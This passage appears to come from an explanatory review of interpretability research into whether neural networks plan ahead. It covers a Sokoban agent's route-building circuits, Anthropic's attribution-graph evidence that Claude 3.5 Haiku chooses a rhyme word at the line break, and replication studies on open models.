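2. *Extending.* Other filters, the *plan extension kernels*, copy the activation in a path channel to the next square along its direction. One kind works forward from boxes and another works backward from targets. Weaker filters pass activation to a channel for a different direction, so a route tends to go straight on until it meets an obstacle and only then to turn.
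3. *Stopping.* Walls and other boundaries add negative values, which cancel any activation that would carry the route into them.
4. *Backtracking.* The extension filters also spread negative values. If a route ends at a wall, the negative value there travels back along it and weakens it, which allows another route to take over.
5. *Choosing.* The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. Where two routes compete for a box, a slightly stronger one soon removes the other.

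The researchers tested several of these steps by intervening in the network. In a level where the network first follows a dead end, they replaced the negative values at the wall with positive ones, and the decoded route went straight through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, changing the sign kept the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels, where they think negative values also have other functions. When they removed the connections through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, two competing routes for a box both stayed active.

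The researchers also used this account to repair a failure. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 grids, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activation faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors made it unstable.

Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension filters, and most showed the mutual suppression clearly. All had the same architecture, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that a different architecture might learn a different method. They also could not explain why small changes to an obstacle sometimes change which route the network selects.

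### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues call the agent's method a learned search. In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They had seen one plan replace another but had not seen several coexist, and they had found no probe that could read a plan's value. The agent's need for thinking time also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine.

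The circuit-level work brought the two accounts closer. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the agent's planning method as bidirectional, and their examples show two routes for one box active at the same time, with a mechanism that chooses between them. Both teams agree that the plan consists mainly of box routes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three papers, so the teams are not fully independent, but they trained their agents separately and used different research methods.

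It is less clear how far the network's choice between routes counts as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network kept the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it kept the short route. The network normally takes the shorter route because it finishes drawing that one first, and they found nothing in it that measures length, although every extra step reduces its reward.

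They nevertheless interpret the activations in the path channels as a learned *value function*, an internal estimate of how good an action is. On this basis, they call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The interpretation has some support, because targets strengthen a route, dead ends weaken it and the agent settles on the strongest one. But rejecting impossible routes and keeping whichever possible one is completed first is much simpler than comparing outcomes. The agent meets Bush and colleagues' condition about evaluation, because it drops plans that it predicts will fail. There is little sign that it chooses between successful plans based on what each would achieve.

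### What the routes contain

The decoded plan contains the routes of the boxes and, much of the time, the path of the agent. It also shows which box goes to which target, because a line connects them. The network doesn't seem to rely on a separate list of these pairings. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, but its F1 score was only 54.3%, and using it to edit the activations changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 4.6% of cases. The order in which the agent pushes the boxes is only partly known. The agent sometimes leaves one box halfway to push another, which saves walking, but the researchers cannot yet explain when it switches.

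Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, much as the cheese channels mark the cheese, and the weights extend routes from there. The plan doesn't include a reason for putting boxes on targets. During training, the agent was rewarded for putting a box on a target and for finishing a level, which requires every box to be on a target. An agent that pursued either reward could form the same routes.

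Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with no agent on the board, and lines of arrows still formed between the boxes and the targets, even though nothing could push the boxes. In some of these levels the lines later disappeared, which the researchers could not explain.

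## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before writing the line?

A Sokoban agent has an obvious reason to plan, since one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which it could do fairly well without preparing any later word. Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether it prepares one anyway, because the first line restricts how the second can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

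### Two ways to reach a rhyme

The prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet, followed by its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense at the end of the second line.

A model could write a rhyming second line by *improvisation*, starting the line without regard to its ending and looking for a word that rhymes and fits only when it gets there. By then, there may be no such word. Or it could *plan*, picking one or more candidate endings before the line begins and then writing toward one of them.

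If the model improvises, it should start the second line with no representation of "rabbit" and combine a preference for words that make sense with a separate preference for words that rhyme just before the last word. If the model plans, its activations should represent "rabbit" before the second line starts, and changing that representation should change the last word and probably some of the words before it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the team expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

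### A replacement model made of features

To look for "rabbit" inside the model, the researchers needed interpretable features like those that Lin and colleagues later used for chess. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, obtained them by training a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLP blocks. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and one token:

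*a* = *e* · *h* if this is above the feature's threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here *h* is the residual stream vector, *e* is the list of weights the feature uses to read it, and *a* is the feature's activation. An active feature adds its own vector, multiplied by *a*, to the imitated output of the MLP block in its own layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about a hundred of which are typically active at any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

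Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases, though the test excluded tokens that the original predicted easily. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the MLP blocks' real outputs and the transcoder's imitations, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt.

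The interactions between features are then simple enough to draw as an *attribution graph*. The weight of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

influence of *s* on *t* = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*, *t*)

where *w*(*s*, *t*) is a fixed number for that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can start from the word "rabbit" at the output, see which features contributed most to it, then see what contributed to those. A full graph can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure typically removes nine in ten of its nodes at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

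A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may produce the same output by a different mechanism. The attention patterns also stay fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

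Tracing "rabbit" backwards showed that important parts of the computation happen at the line break between the two lines. Features on the token "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the line break for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then activate other features, on the token just before the last word, that make the model output "rabbit".

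A token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so the model computed any features at the line break before writing the second line. The word "rabbit" does not appear in the prompt, so the features cannot be copied from it.

The rhyme seems to explain why "rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates at the line break. A sentence about a carrot may well bring up "rabbit" by simple association, but "habit" has nothing to do with carrots and shares only the rhyme with "rabbit". The graph also connects both candidates to the rhyme features. However, it contains other groups of features that favour particular sounds, such as the "ab" in "grab", so the candidates are one of several influences on the last word.

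### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features at the line break. They suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. In the first tests, they kept the rest of the second line fixed and measured how the probability of the last word changed. In later tests, they let the model write the whole line again, with 500 samples for each experiment.

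When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a new line that ended in "habit", the other candidate. The line still rhymed and made sense. They also injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The model then wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme.

If the model checked for rhyme when it reached the last word, the check should have made "green" less likely. But the line lost its rhyme, so in this case the sound of the first line seems to have influenced the ending largely through the candidates at the line break, and replacing them removed the rhyme as well.

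In both experiments the model wrote a new line to fit the new ending, much as the Sokoban agent filled in the rest of its route after part of it was rewritten.

### The same edit elsewhere in the line

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

Suppression could work only at the line break, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there. Injection could have worked at any token, including the one just before the last word, where an improvising model would choose its rhyme, but it had no effect there. The "green" feature therefore does not directly cause the model to output "green". It is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when misspelt, and the model treats it as the ending of the next line only at the line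 break. Someone who saw the feature active without knowing its position could not tell whether the model had planned the word or just read it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out two weaknesses of this experiment. It used a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues give no number for how strongly they steered. An edit that does nothing at one token might work there if it were stronger. In Jacopin's own tests on small open models, the most effective strength differed by a factor of 25 between setups.

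### Writing towards the last word

To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break appear in this graph too, and they promote features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The planned noun thus influences how the line introduces it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different word in place of "like", one that led towards "habit".

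*What's the plan?* (2026), a later study of rhyming in language models, requires evidence of both forward and backward planning before it counts a case as implicit planning. The carrot couplet provides both, although the evidence for backward planning consists of one graph, the test that followed it, and the lines the model rewrote.

Some of those rewritten lines are persuasive evidence that the edit changed more than the final word. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model's own second line ended in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line was about a meadow. With "rabbit" injected, the moon lit the path of a single white rabbit. If the edit had affected only the final word, the model would have written "Illuminating the peaceful" before "green" or "rabbit".

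In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the injected word mostly appeared at the end of the line, where the rhyme belongs. A change of topic could explain why a line about rabbits contains the word, but not why the word comes at the end. A simple push towards a word should make it appear as soon as possible, as happened in Jacopin's small models, where the injected word usually became the first word of the line.

### How often it works

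Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that is 35 successes in 50, and with so few trials the true rate could be roughly 55% to 80%. The published examples also suggest that successes were counted loosely, since one "rabbit" injection produced a line that ended in "hare". This may mean that the feature represents the animal as much as the word, which would weaken the case that it plans a rhyme.

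In other examples, the model wrote strained lines to reach the injected ending. It wrote that a bot named Claude, which was "never flawed", tried to be "helpful and green", and in a poem about boxes of books, that the stories made the pages hop like a rabbit.

These injections show that Claude 3.5 Haiku will usually write towards a word that researchers put at the line break, but not how often the model puts one there by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. If the transcoder is missing features, the true share of planned poems is higher than half. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model improvised.

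The researchers estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe the published cases as proofs that a mechanism exists, drawn from a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic, it takes a person a few hours to understand one graph, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. The carrot couplet is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it gives little indication of how often the model does so.

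### A result that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or its transcoder, so, as Jacopin notes, nobody outside the company has checked the steering experiment from end to end. Another group of researchers, in a project description on the funding site Manifund, complained that Anthropic had offered only one piece of evidence for one prompt. That is an exaggeration, given the 25 poems, but it is true of the two most detailed findings, the sweep over positions and the graph for "like".

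People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. Their work can show whether the technique is sound, but not what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Open models also differ in whether the rhyme depends on the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found this dependence only in Gemma-3-27B.

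A second method provides some support, although it too comes from the company that makes the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a way to turn activations into ordinary sentences. For a simple couplet, these sentences described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end its rhyme with "rabbit". This agrees with the earlier finding and does not depend on a transcoder. But Opus 4.6 came out almost a year after the carrot couplet, so it may have learned from its training text that "rabbit" is the expected answer.

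### One line, in a form the user asked for

The plan covers a single line of about eight words. The prompt was for a rhyming couplet, so the position and approximate sound of the rhyming word were set before the model started writing. A paragraph of prose has no such fixed point. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the model uses the same mechanisms for metrical verse, paragraphs and computer code.

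"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the model as working backwards from its "longer-term goals". The goal here, ending a line with "rabbit", is a short-term one that serves the rhyme, which in turn serves the user's request. The "rabbit" features would look the same in a model that wanted to please the user and in one that had only learned how couplets go.

The couplet is also a simple case because a single word can stand for the whole plan. The model can keep several endings available by activating several features at once, but it cannot have a ready-made feature for every possible argument or program. Lindsey and colleagues presume that features combine to represent more complex plans, but leave open how they do so.

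## Do other language models settle on a word before they reach it?

Several teams have run tests like the carrot experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reached very different conclusions. *What's the plan?* calls planning for a later word a universal mechanism and reports it in models with as few as one billion weights. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model more than twice that size, and concluded that it improvised.

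### Forward and backward planning as conditions

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a strict definition, under which a model plans only if the same internal representation of a later word produces both forward and backward planning. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also led the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

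Hanna and Ameisen don't accept decoding as evidence of planning. If a model had learned only to write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because it will write "accountant" next. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 need "an", and gave them to five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. A model can score well by always writing "a", so they scored the two articles separately.

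All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, though the two smallest always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights got some of the "an" cases right, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of them. A second task tested "is" and "are" with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Smaller models could do the subtraction but failed to match the verb to the answer, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". A Spanish version with "el" and "la" gave weaker results.

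To find out how the larger models choose, the researchers used transcoders similar to Anthropic's. In the largest of the five models, features for accounting are already active on the word "is". They activate features that promote "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". When the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero, the model got fewer of the "an" cases right. When they multiplied the same features by five in cases where a model had failed, it wrote "an" much more often. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The "a" cases hardly changed, as one would expect if the models write "a" by default and write "an" only when other features promote it.

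Two simpler explanations are possible. The features for "accountant" might push directly towards "an", with a general preference for some article explaining the rest of the effect. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through the features for the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where the words are much less likely to form a single unit. That is a reasonable answer, but the model is still planning only one word ahead.

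The middle-sized models seem to have the same mechanism but do not always use it. Far fewer features for the planned noun were active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they succeeded. The largest model had many such features active in both cases.

*What's the plan?* includes a similar test on 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers took pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one noun in each pair. At the question mark, they steered the model towards the other noun. In all 23 models, both the answer and the article before it changed.

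This doesn't contradict the Qwen-3 result, because steering can shift the share of "an" in a model whose own choice of article is unreliable. The design also helped the small models, because each prompt began with two finished answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and the researchers kept only nouns whose questions small models could mostly answer.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Rhyming requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them write a second line for each. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

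After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the sound "-ayed", which then led to "laid". The sound was available from the start of the second line, but the heads copied it only at this point.

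To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. The largest model then ended its line with the new sound about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes 60% of the time. This meets the condition for forward planning, at least in the two largest models.

Backward planning requires the words before the rhyme to help the model reach it. The researchers took the lines written with and without steering toward a new rhyme, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model supply the ending. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so although steering had changed the middle words, the new ones did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the old ones did.

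Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent, although the results for the two largest models slightly favour it. They also found a more local kind of planning. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features while models continued simple children's stories, the larger models often wrote a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect was sensitive to how strongly they added the features.

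### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

*What's the plan?* reports much more positive results on couplets with a simpler method. The researchers collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds, averaged the activations for each sound and steered with 1.5 times the difference between two averages. They steered at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and chose the position and layer with the greatest effect for each model. The model then wrote the second line without further steering. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new sound about as often as unsteered lines ended in their own. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the models that rhymed worst without steering.

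The researchers measured backward planning by *regeneration*. One model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". This prompt no longer contains the word to rhyme with. If the model still chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words of the line must make that rhyme more likely.

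Every model did better than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme sound about as well as ordinary lines led to their own. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The two studies of backward planning used different tests, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and left the steering on. Either could supply a rhyme sound without help from the second line, so it would be hard to see whether the second line had been preparing for the rhyme. The regeneration test is more sensitive because it removes the first line and the steering.

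However, regeneration also counts very late preparation. One of the unsteered lines ended "though the day and the night". "Night" is the obvious way to complete "the day and the", and the model could have chosen that phrase three words before the end. The study's analysis of Gemma2 9B also suggests late preparation. Two attention heads account for between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect in the four couplets examined, and they usually influence the output only towards the end of the line. This is close to the local planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

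### A rhyme that models store but do not use

The strongest evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from the line break. Finding rhyme information at the last word of the first line is less surprising, because the model has just read that word, whereas the line break has no sound of its own. In *What's the plan?*, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui examined the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest models, probes at the line break did much better than probes on the first words of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. On ordinary text, however, probes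 that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line was either "She felt a sudden sense of fright," or the same line ending in "fear". They patched the activations of one token from the second version into the first and counted how often the next line the model wrote rhymed with "fear". One such line was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

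| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme stored at the line break. The rhyme could also be decoded there in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but replacing it changed almost nothing in their output. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up the sound simply because it attends to the previous word, while later tokens get the rhyme from that word directly. Unlike the rhymes in these models, the winning lines that the chess network found but did not play still received some weight.

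In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect moves to the line break, where patching a single layer changes up to 63% of lines. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only what these heads carry from the last word to the line break changed 57% of lines, while doing the same with random sets of heads changed none.

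The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect varied between 40% and 90% across pairs. The line break is also not the model's only source for the rhyme. *What's the plan?* reports that Gemma3 27B still planned well when researchers blocked attention to either the line break or the last word alone, but failed when they blocked both.

### Small models and the last token before the rhyme

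The studies that come closest to Anthropic's method use much smaller models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) first reported a replication of the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, such as "-out", and injected a feature for "around" at one token at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near one in twenty million until the injection reached one particular token, where the probability jumped to 46%.

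But this position was the last token of the prompt, and a feature injected immediately before the output can make the model produce a word even if it had planned nothing. Jacopin revised the paper in July 2026 to say that the line break has no effect in these models, and that only the existence of a single effective position had replicated.

Jacopin's main proposal is *prolepsis*, in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the commitment forward and no later layer corrects it. This does not require planning across the text, because a model could commit in an early layer at the same token where it writes the word. Jacopin also suggests that models need more than 16 layers to hold on to a rhyme, because Llama 3.2 1B has 16 and rhymes unreliably while Gemma has 26. Jacopin calls this a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in their training data and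 design. Ma and Rui's results count somewhat against it, because patching the last word redirected the rhyme in 59% of lines from a Llama model of the same size.

In "Planning or Improvisation?" (September 2026), Jacopin tested the Claude result more carefully, using seven combinations of four open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion weights) and six transcoders. The injection again worked at a single position in each combination, at or just before the end of the prompt. It raised the probability of the new word enough to change the text in only two of the seven. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, so the location mainly shows where an injection can most easily influence the next word. A search of all the active features at the line breaks found no concentration of features that pointed to the coming rhyme.

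These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also cut the poems off at the last line break and let the models write the whole final line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match it. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about," kept the poem's original rhyme. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, 17 had the new rhyme without steering and none had it with steering. Steering raised the total number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38, but many of these only repeated the injected word.

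A transcoder might lack the relevant features, so Jacopin replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the third line. The next line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected a true switching rate of about 1.4%. The activations in the two poems differed, so the line break contained information about the word before it, but the model did not use that information for the rhyme.

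### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test for planning that works on any kind of text. They look for a feature that points to a later word and then suppress that feature. They call the model's behaviour planning only if the suppression changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word from the output. In the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step.

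The researchers also gave the model short programming tasks and tested the first 60 it solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 were inconclusive. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma after the name of the list, features for the "1" that would later select that element were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The comma is needed before the "1", much as "an" is needed before "accountant".

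Another of their examples is much less convincing. The model had to find the *n*th tetrahedral number and used a formula that contains *n* + 2. The earliest feature that the test labels as a plan for this "2" is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. That word comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, and a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so the feature cannot contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing it probably disrupted how the model processed the task. The test therefore also needs to check that the text up to a given position contains enough information for the model to plan there.

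Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Without it, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, the model had features for both the correct "2" and a competing minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it can already form.

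### The results side by side

| Study | Models | Evidence required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | A feature causes the later word and shapes the words before it | Reliable for "an" only at 14 billion; in couplets forward but hardly backward |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Steering one early token changes the ending and the words leading to it | Planning in all models, stronger in larger ones |
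| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching a position changes the rhyme | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, two versions | Suppressing a feature removes the later word and changes those in between | Improvises the couplet, plans in some code |
| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Injection works at a single position | Replicates, but at the last token before the word |
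| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Editing the line break changes the rhyme | No effect found |

### Are the models too small?

Model size clearly matters. In Qwen-3, the correct use of "an" improves steadily with the number of weights, and Ma and Rui found that the rhyme is easier to decode at the line break in larger models. Jacopin's negative results come from models that the September paper estimates to be a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they are weak evidence about Haiku. Jacopin describes the line-break effect as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

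Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma-3-27B uses it, but the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't, and according to *What's the plan?* the much smaller Gemma2 9B does. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3-27B different. One difference is that Gemma-3 tokenizes the comma and the line break separately, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one token. This can't be the whole explanation, because patching the line break had no effect in the smaller Gemma-3 models.

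Training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model will first exhaust simpler ways of improving its predictions. Ordinary pre-training also does little to reward planning. The model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the real token, whatever it predicted. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a poor choice of article would affect what follows.

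No one has yet tested this by comparing models that differ only in their training. In *What's the plan?*, instruction-tuned models have higher planning scores, which is consistent with it, but they also rhyme better, and planning scores rise with rhyming ability.

### What the methods can miss

The transcoders for open models are much smaller than Anthropic's and will probably miss more planned words. Jacopin also selected features by the words they directly promote, which favours features that act just before a word is written. Patching avoids these problems because it replaces the whole activation, so the negative results from patching are the most informative.

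These results still concern only the line break. If a model can read the rhyme from the last word of the first line, replacing the line break leaves that source intact. A negative result therefore shows that the model does not rely on the line break, but it may still prepare its rhyme from another position. Jacopin patched only the line break and tokens in the middle of the line, so the September result does not conflict with successful steering at the last word.

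The choice of layer also matters. The April paper reports that six methods without a transcoder, including steering with average differences, never produced the intended rhyme word. In September, Jacopin repeated the steering from *What's the plan?* on three models. It cut the rate of rhyming from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin used a fixed layer four fifths of the way through each network, while *What's the plan?* used the best layer for each model, which was typically an early one when steering at the last word. By a late layer, other tokens may already have copied the rhyme from the last word, as happens in Gemma-3-27B, so steering the last word there is too late to change the rhyme.

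### When is a stored sound a plan?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour. In most open models, changing the early-layer activations at the last word of a line changes the rhyme of the next line. *What's the plan?* counts this as forward planning, because an early representation determines a later word. Ma and Rui describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word, and do not treat the behaviour as evidence that the model has formed a plan at the line break.

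The more cautious description seems right for this part of the evidence. To rhyme with "fright", a model has to retain the word's sound, whether or not it has planned the next line. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in its activations is therefore close to replacing the word in the prompt. "Night", "light" and "bright" all satisfy the rhyme, so the evidence for backward planning has to come from the words that follow. The studies of Qwen-3 and Gemma2 9B both suggest that models do most of their preparation near the end of the line.

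Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have gone further, since its features at the line break stood for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Even the result for Gemma-3-27B does not establish that the model had chosen a word by that point. Ma and Rui's probes could often predict the final word at the line break, but in their patching experiment they counted any ending that rhymed with the new word as a success. The experiment therefore shows only that the model uses a rhyme sound stored at the line break.

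## How far ahead do language models prepare their output?

A rhyming couplet gives a model a fixed point to prepare for, but most writing does not. Several studies have therefore examined more generally how far ahead a model prepares its output, from the next few words to a whole answer.

### Why training on the next token rewards preparation

In pre-training, the *loss* at a position is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum of the losses over all positions. At first sight, this sum does not reward a model for preparing tokens further ahead.

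Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why it does. Attention heads at a later position copy in information from the vectors at earlier positions, so the later loss depends on those earlier vectors. Training adjusts the weights according to the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the network. For the vector *h*(*i*) at position *i*, in any layer below the last, the gradient of the total loss is

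∂*ℓ*(*i*)/∂*h*(*i*) + ∂*ℓ*(*i*+1)/∂*h*(*i*) + … + ∂*ℓ*(*n*)/∂*h*(*i*)

Here *ℓ*(*j*) is the loss at position *j*, and *n* is the last position. The first term pushes the network to make *h*(*i*) useful for predicting the next token. The other terms push it to make *h*(*i*) useful for predicting later tokens, and they exist only because attention connects the positions.

In the sentence "The Colosseum, which opened in AD 80, is in Rome", a model doesn't need the city to predict the comma after "Colosseum". But if it computes the city at "Colosseum", an attention head can copy the result to the last "in", which lowers the loss on "Rome". This also saves layers, because the vector at "in" no longer has to go from the landmark to the city within a single pass.

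This is consistent with the earlier point that pre-training does little to reward planning. During pre-training, a model gains nothing by choosing words that make later ones easier to predict, but it does benefit from storing information that later predictions can use.

### Preparation or by-product?

Information about later tokens could end up in a vector in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching* and *breadcrumbs*. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the present token, because it will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes whatever best predicts the present token, and this happens to be useful later as well. A probe would find the information in both cases.

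To separate them, the researchers used *myopic training*, in which later positions still read the earlier vectors but the gradient from a later loss no longer flows back into those vectors. Only the first term of the sum above remains, so training doesn't reward the model for pre-caching. If a myopic model predicts as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough. The researchers call any shortfall the *myopia gap*.

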